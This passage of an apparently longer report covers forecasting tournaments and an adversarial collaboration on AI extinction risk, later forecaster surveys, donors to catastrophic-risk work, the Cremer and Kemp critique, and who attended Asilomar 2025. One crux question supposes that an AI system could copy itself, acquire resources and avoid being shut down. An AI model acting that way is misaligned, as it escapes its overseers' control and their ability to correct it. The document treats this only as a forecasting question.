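People can work together without agreeing, but many conveners also hope to change minds. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) could persuade each other. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

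The participants answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some of which looked ahead to 2100. A recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said they would work in teams and write explanations meant to persuade others. Accurate teams could win cash prizes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. But nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize, so the rewards for accuracy were much weaker on the questions that divided people most.

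In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

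Karger and colleagues find this hard to explain if people weigh evidence methodically. They think participants more likely looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would never be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run.

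That fits their explanation, but also others. For example, someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. The evidence also concerns the worried participants, but the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade.

Some readers thought the participants had never properly debated AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had not met the case for it before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb it alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote that after so long on LessWrong he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI advances were hype. He was "unprepared to explain" why he disagreed with them.

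### Eight weeks with the other side

In response to these objections, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

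The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI might be so important. They could also question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other group. Each had to summarise the other's views, and then they looked for a "crux", an event by 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk. Moderators joined most calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

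At the start and end, everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Worried group, start | Worried group, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
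| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, which could have come from the discussions. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they didn't move in any clear direction.

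The conversations may have contributed little even to the small convergence. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people for their extreme views, and such people often give somewhat more moderate answers when asked again. The study had no comparison group that made the same forecasts twice without talking to the other side.

### Why they stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations and found moderate evidence against the simplest, that the two groups had not listened or had misunderstood each other. Participants put in many hours and could summarise each other's arguments well. The conversations seem to have taught people what the other side thought without persuading them.

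Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

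A crux can be useful and still settle little. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried person puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring development by 2030. Their estimate will fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by probability, these average 25%, as they must if the person is consistent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). The development would change this person's mind a lot, but by their own estimate there is an 80% chance that it won't happen and they will end up slightly more worried than before.

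The gap was also much too wide for ordinary evidence to close. By Bayes' rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% should raise it to 25% only after seeing evidence more than 300 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Few arguments are that strong, and the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments anyway. They said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would impress them more.

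The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics' median probability that AI would surpass people at most economically useful mental work by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. They disagreed mainly about speed. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

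Definitions account for only part of this dispute. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a less extreme outcome, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. These are closer in relative terms than 25% and 0.10%, but still far apart.

The two groups disagreed because they held different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is foolish, and in eight weeks of conversation nobody found a way to test which of them applies to AI.

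Each group also said it would learn a great deal from seeing whether its own peers changed their minds, which may be the most useful finding for conveners. A sceptic is more likely to listen to another sceptic who has become worried than to an AI safety researcher who has always been worried. John Glass and Kate Adamala were persuasive opponents of mirror bacteria for a similar reason.

In other fields, adversarial collaborations seem to change some minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who had tried one described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theory, but many came away with a better idea of when it held. These results are self-reported. Collaborators in most sciences can also run an experiment together, which isn't possible for questions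 about the end of the century.

### Nobody has won the argument yet

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, but they don't clearly show whose judgement to trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, on which experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did worse. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%, but it did so in July 2025.

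Across all participants, accuracy on the short-term questions, which covered the past three years, did not correlate with estimates of long-term risk. The short-term results therefore don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. The result could change as more answers come in, with the next large batch due in 2030.

Bringing many forecasters together can help even if they never agree. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's. Combining forecasts helps less when two camps are as far apart as those in the adversarial collaboration. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric average, which forecasters often prefer for very small probabilities, is about 1.5%. A government that wanted a single number would have to choose between these averages, and that choice would affect the result more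 than anything the participants learned from each other.

A government may not need to know the probability of catastrophe to choose a policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance that most of humanity would die called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Another told the worried group that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." People whose risk estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred could still support the same safety tests.

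### Forecasts in 2026

By 2026, experts' and superforecasters' views on how important AI will be, and how soon, had moved much closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a large panel of both groups. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. For one question, participants rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9.

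| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of AI's impact by 2040, asked in mid-2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| The same question in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Median date, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year by which AI is as likely as not to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |

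The gap in the ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months, and most of the change came from the superforecasters. On the last two questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. In 2022 they expected slower progress, at least on the mathematics olympiad, where they predicted the first AI gold medal in 2035 and the experts predicted it in 2030.

The panel members did not meet to persuade each other, so a meeting can't explain the change. The most likely cause is that AI kept improving faster than people had expected, and superforecasters had underestimated its progress by more. AI was still outpacing expectations during the survey. The experts thought that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks about 3.4 hours long with 80% success. Before the survey closed, testers reported that an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours.

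But the survey had no question about extinction, so it can't show whether the groups are any closer on the question that divided them in 2022. In 2023, the sceptics and the worried group agreed that very capable AI was coming this century but still disagreed about the danger. The 2026 panel also includes economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, who may be less worried than the AI safety researchers in the earlier project. About 70% of the panel's superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

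### How far the findings carry over

None of these studies tested a meeting between risk communities. The Harvard researchers all worked in medicine, the participants in each Scialog conference shared a scientific topic, and the hurricane prevented a meeting among political scientists. Biosecurity specialists and AI developers have less in common than the people in any of these groups. If Harvard's session had no effect on a neurologist and a cancer specialist, there is little reason to expect more from a 90-minute session between communities, unless the organisers give people a shared problem and money to work on it.

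The researchers also measured things that are easy to count, such as joint grants and articles. A security researcher might learn at a meeting whom to call about a dangerous flaw and never write a paper with that person. These counts would miss that connection, even though the call could matter more than any paper.

The findings on belief probably apply most directly to disputes like the one over bird flu experiments, where the two sides also understood each other and could not run a test to settle the question. They apply less well to mirror bacteria, where scientists did change their minds. Most of the specialists Relman consulted could check part of the argument themselves and had no settled opinion to defend. The forecasters had held their opinions for months or longer, and Rosenberg and colleagues had picked them because they disagreed.

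Conveners could find out more by running their own experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Harvard's, they would need about 24,000 pairs who shared a session and as many who didn't, by the usual formula for comparing two percentages. The pairs who shared a session would fill 38 rooms of 36 people, far more than the 300 or so who came to Asilomar in 2025. For an effect as large as Scialog's, they would need only about 80 pairs of each kind, and 14 groups of four would provide 84 pairs who shared a session. The true numbers would be somewhat higher, because one sociable person can affect many pairs. But a conference of 60 people could try to detect an effect that large if the organisers assigned people to small groups at random and asked a year later who had worked with whom.

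## Who pays for the meetings, and who is left out?

Governments pay for official meetings such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Unofficial meetings on catastrophic risk have relied heavily on a few wealthy donors, and critics think this has narrowed who comes and what they discuss.

### Where the money came from

Jaan Tallinn co-founded CSER and gave it its first funding. According to an early notice from CSER, two more private donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, then agreed to support a year of workshops, lectures and fundraising. CSER had also applied to the European Research Council, a public funder, which ranked the application highly but rejected it in the final round. The centre depended on rich individuals partly because it couldn't get public money.

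Charities later gave more money. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes a grant that covered the years of the first two Cambridge conferences. The foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes a second grant, meant partly to build up "a diverse set of global stakeholders". In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, funded a ten-year Cambridge centre on AI with partners in Oxford, London and Berkeley (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*).

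Technology fortunes supplied most of the larger sums. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) lists several of these gifts and totals what Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had given by December 2021: $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other work on global catastrophic risk. Some of the AI money was unrelated to existential risk. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) gives the total of his own giving for that year.

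| Donor | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | CSER, 2015–2018 | $2.7 million |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | CSER, 2019–2022 | $1.6 million |
| Leverhulme Trust | Cambridge AI centre, ten years | just over $15 million |
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Future of Humanity Institute, by 2021 | over $14 million |
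| Open Philanthropy | CSET, at Georgetown University | $55 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | All his grants in 2024 | $51 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Fellowships to attend Asilomar in 2025 | $250,000 |

The last grant, from Open Philanthropy's *Science History Institute Conference Fellowships*, is the only one in the table for a single meeting, and it is by far the smallest. Meetings are cheap compared with salaries. Donors probably influence meetings more by deciding which organisations can afford to employ the attendees than by paying for the meetings themselves.

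Tallinn's 2025 grants funded organisations working on different dangers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains how twelve evaluators helped to distribute $34.3 million. Each estimated how much good extra money would do at each organisation and revised the estimates after talking to the others. Tallinn then decided how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. The money went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR.AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the DNA-screening project SecureDNA and dozens of others. Staff from these organisations might well disagree at a conference, but their employers all depend partly on Tallinn's funding.

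Tallinn seems to see this as a problem. He has called his fund "ridiculously contested" and wants applicants to raise money more widely. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was promises to match other people's donations, so a recipient has to find other donors before it can collect that money.

### The case against a narrow field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp first circulated *Democratising Risk* in 2021, when both worked on existential risk themselves. They begin with the people in the field, who are concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its most influential writers share what Cremer and Kemp call a techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs:

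- Humans should explore becoming something more than human (transhumanism).
- The best future is the one with the greatest total wellbeing (total utilitarianism).
- Effects on the far future should often decide what people do now (strong longtermism).

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three views. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, 90% of the 760 transhumanist association members surveyed were men. This evidence is indirect, because neither survey asked existential-risk researchers what they believe. Cremer and Kemp also accept that nobody knows how many members of the public would agree with transhumanist ideas.

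Cremer and Kemp argue that these values have shaped the definition of existential risk itself. Bostrom's definition includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". By that standard, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a fair, sustainable society that lasts a billion years without much new technology are both existential catastrophes. Many people would call such a society a success. Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is.

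The same values can dominate a calculation. Suppose, as Bostrom does, that there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could live in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then save, on average:

10⁵⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² lives

That is vastly more people than have ever lived, so almost any project that might reduce the risk slightly would count for more than saving everyone now alive. But the result depends almost entirely on the first number, which nobody can check. A person who thinks possible people matter less than living ones would get a very different answer.

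Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field has borrowed too little from people who study ordinary disasters. Those researchers examine the hazard, how exposed and vulnerable people are to it, and the harm a response might do. Existential-risk scholars have more often listed hazards and asked whether each could kill everyone. That method can miss dangers that arise when hazards combine. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet may look fairly safe by itself. But if a nuclear war stopped the spraying for long enough, the suppressed warming would arrive very quickly.

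Finally, Cremer and Kemp worry that the proposed remedies could do harm. Bostrom considered a world in which almost anyone could build a devastating weapon, and suggested that preventing disaster there might require everyone to wear cameras and microphones. They fear that an authoritarian government would find this idea useful whether or not such a weapon existed. They cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster.

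They want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on policies before governments adopt them, and they want a more diverse field. Their argument is partly about accuracy. In models by Lu Hong and Scott Page, a diverse group can solve problems better than one whose members are individually more able but think alike.

### Replies, and changes since 2021

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field seeks influence and has gained some, so it is not enough to reply that scholars only publish ideas and don't make decisions. The UN Secretary-General has used the term "existential risks" in a major report, and Boris Johnson cited Ord while prime minister of Britain.

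Cremer and Kemp's faith in democracy is harder to defend from their own examples. An elected government passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The United States also lets the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp would probably say that elections aren't enough and that citizens need to deliberate together. They may be right, but their main example of successful deliberation is climate policy, where most of the evidence is public.

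Part of their critique now looks out of date. They complained that the field treated dangerous technologies as nearly impossible to stop, and cited a 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war as evidence that governments can stop them. Since they wrote, the Future of Life Institute has called for a pause in AI development. The mirror-life scientists, whose inquiry began partly with a suggestion from Open Philanthropy, have also asked everyone not to make mirror bacteria.

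Funders have also tried to support a wider range of people, though it is unclear how much the critique influenced them. Open Philanthropy gave $212,510 to the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking group, for a website about AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund assigned three of its twelve evaluators to look for projects on fairness, including Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. The fund recommended $369,000 for the ILINA Program, which supports African researchers.

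The fairness evaluators accounted for $1.8 million of the 2025 total, or about 5%, although the fund had planned for $2 million to $4 million. The three evaluators who concentrated on freedom had the same planned budget but accounted for $14 million. However, evaluators could support any project, and applicants who said their work concerned fairness, alone or together with freedom, received $14.3 million, or 42% of the total. Applicants can easily tick a box marked "fairness", so the share that went to fairness work was probably between 5% and 42%.

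For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, along with another fairness track, which aims to empower "the global majority". According to its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the fund can support charities in any country except those "considered adversarial to the US", which probably rules out Chinese ones. The range of recipients is wider, but all the money still comes from Tallinn.

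### Who got into Asilomar in 2025?

The organisers of the 2025 Spirit of Asilomar meeting wanted to avoid the narrowness of the original 1975 meeting. Cernea Clark reports that Luis Campos, one of the organisers, acknowledged in the opening speech that some people remember the 1975 meeting as an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

Some campaigners thought the new meeting was no better. On the meeting's second day, GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) publicised a statement in which 49 organisations and 41 individuals rejected it as "a closed-door event of screened participants geared towards those who stand to gain." GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops and signed the statement, adds that several scientists critical of biotechnology applied and failed to get in. It doesn't name them or say how many other applicants the organisers turned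 away, so readers can't tell whether critics were rejected more often than others.

The 2025 meeting was selective, but much broader than its 1975 predecessor. The zoologist and historian Matthew Cobb, who attended, wrote about it for the Los Angeles Review of Books. In 1975 nearly all the participants were white, few were women, and nobody came from China or the Global South. In 2025 they came from six continents, and a fifth were younger researchers. The 2025 participants included African and South American campaigners for genetically modified crops, European and American critics, and Indigenous people who wanted control over the use of their regions' genetic resources.

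Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds, one of the critics, attended on a grant. In *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, Kosmehl (2025) writes that most participants worked in biotechnology and had trained in the United States. Kosmehl adds that people from the Global South attended but had no part in organising or structuring the working groups.

Margaret Karembu, a Kenyan who directs the ISAAA AfriCenter, chaired the meeting's discussions on communication and community. She felt privileged to be among "the few Africans" there. ICGEB's *The Future of Biotech Governance* (2025), a press release from an intergovernmental research centre, reports that people from 16 of the centre's member countries attended, including the centre's South African governor. But chairing a discussion gives someone less power than choosing the subjects, and the four lead organisers worked at American institutions.

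Wider membership didn't guarantee discussion of the hardest subjects. The organisers had highlighted gain-of-function research, and opponents of gene drives were present, but Cobb heard little debate on either. Money may have discouraged some arguments. Kosmehl writes that when someone suggested researchers refuse funds from DARPA, the American military's research agency, to avoid work with military uses, people laughed politely and one replied, "Then we wouldn't have any projects left."

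In *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, Bossu (2025) concludes that participants accepted new technologies without questioning whether they should exist. This isn't quite fair, since some participants signed a statement against creating mirror life. Bossu also mentions a statement calling for "red lines" that scientists would not cross.

### Participation from poorer countries

A meeting that leaves people out can miss problems that matter later. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises the political scientist Shobita Parthasarathy's argument that this happened at the 1975 conference. The scientists concentrated on physical safety and did not foresee later disputes over patents and genetically modified crops. Some governments in the Global South banned certain uses of biotechnology, while Western scientists dismissed their concerns.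 Parthasarathy thinks listening earlier would have increased public trust in both rich and poor countries.

But people from poorer countries don't all want the same thing. Karembu wants safety rules in proportion to the risk and a better count of what societies lose by delaying useful products. Kosmehl reports that Indigenous peoples usually ask for strict regulation at UN negotiations on biodiversity. An organiser who invites only a few people can therefore get very different advice depending on who they are.

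The figures for most meetings are too crude to show who had a say. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* reports that more than 150 people from 28 countries attended the Bletchley summit, and the figures for the Singapore and IASEAI meetings also count countries. These country counts don't distinguish a country that sends one student from one that sends half the speakers.

BIGSUR, a group of biotechnology regulators, offers more useful evidence because it held its first two meetings, both in 2023, on different continents. *Experiences, learnings and perspectives in the regulation of agricultural biotechnology* lists the countries that took part.

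| | Buenos Aires, May 2023 | Nairobi, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American countries | 10 | 6 |
| African countries | 3 | 11 |
| Asian countries | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 19 |

The number of African countries represented nearly quadrupled when the regulators held their second meeting in Nairobi. The venue may not explain the whole increase, because Kenya also helped to organise the meeting, which gave an African government a share in setting the agenda. The regulators were discussing crops, but travel costs and contacts also affect who attends meetings on catastrophic risk. Fellowships can bring individuals to California or Cambridge, whereas the Nairobi meeting brought together officials from much of the continent.

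Participants in the 2025 Asilomar meeting have also begun to publish their own conclusions. *The Spirit of Asilomar* (Molla et al., 2025) discusses lessons for governing biotechnology. Its writers include researchers based in India, Kenya and Indonesia, two of them from the meeting's group of younger leaders.

### Breadth and candour

Inviting more people gives a meeting a better claim to speak for others, but it can make specialists less willing to discuss dangerous details or criticise their employers. The mirror-life scientists dealt with this by starting in private and widening the discussion later. As a result, Kosmehl noticed, people at Asilomar treated mirror life as a subject that others had already discussed. The broad meeting could endorse the warning, but it came too late to influence how the scientists framed the problem.

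Small groups aren't always candid either. A few weeks before the 1975 meeting, its organiser Paul Berg was horrified to learn that two universities had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique of genetic engineering. Cobb points out that if this had become public at the time, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. Meanwhile, the friendly Soviet delegates were involved in a secret biological weapons programme.

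Cremer and Kemp distinguish studying a risk from deciding whether to accept it, which suggests a way to divide the discussion between specialists and citizens. Specialists may need privacy to discuss how someone could make a pathogen more dangerous. Citizens don't need those details to decide how much surveillance they would tolerate, or whether a possible vaccine is worth a small chance of a pandemic. But they do need an estimate of that chance, and the experts in the bird flu dispute could not agree on one. Whoever chose the experts to brief a citizens' assembly could largely determine its answer, so the assembly would need to hear from both sides.

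Some secrecy does nothing for safety. Participants in a closed meeting could publish who funds them and which patents they hold without revealing anything about a pathogen or a software flaw. Three of the twelve people who evaluated Tallinn's 2025 grants chose to remain anonymous. They may have had good reasons, such as avoiding pressure from applicants, but their anonymity makes it harder for outsiders to see who influences the field's funding.
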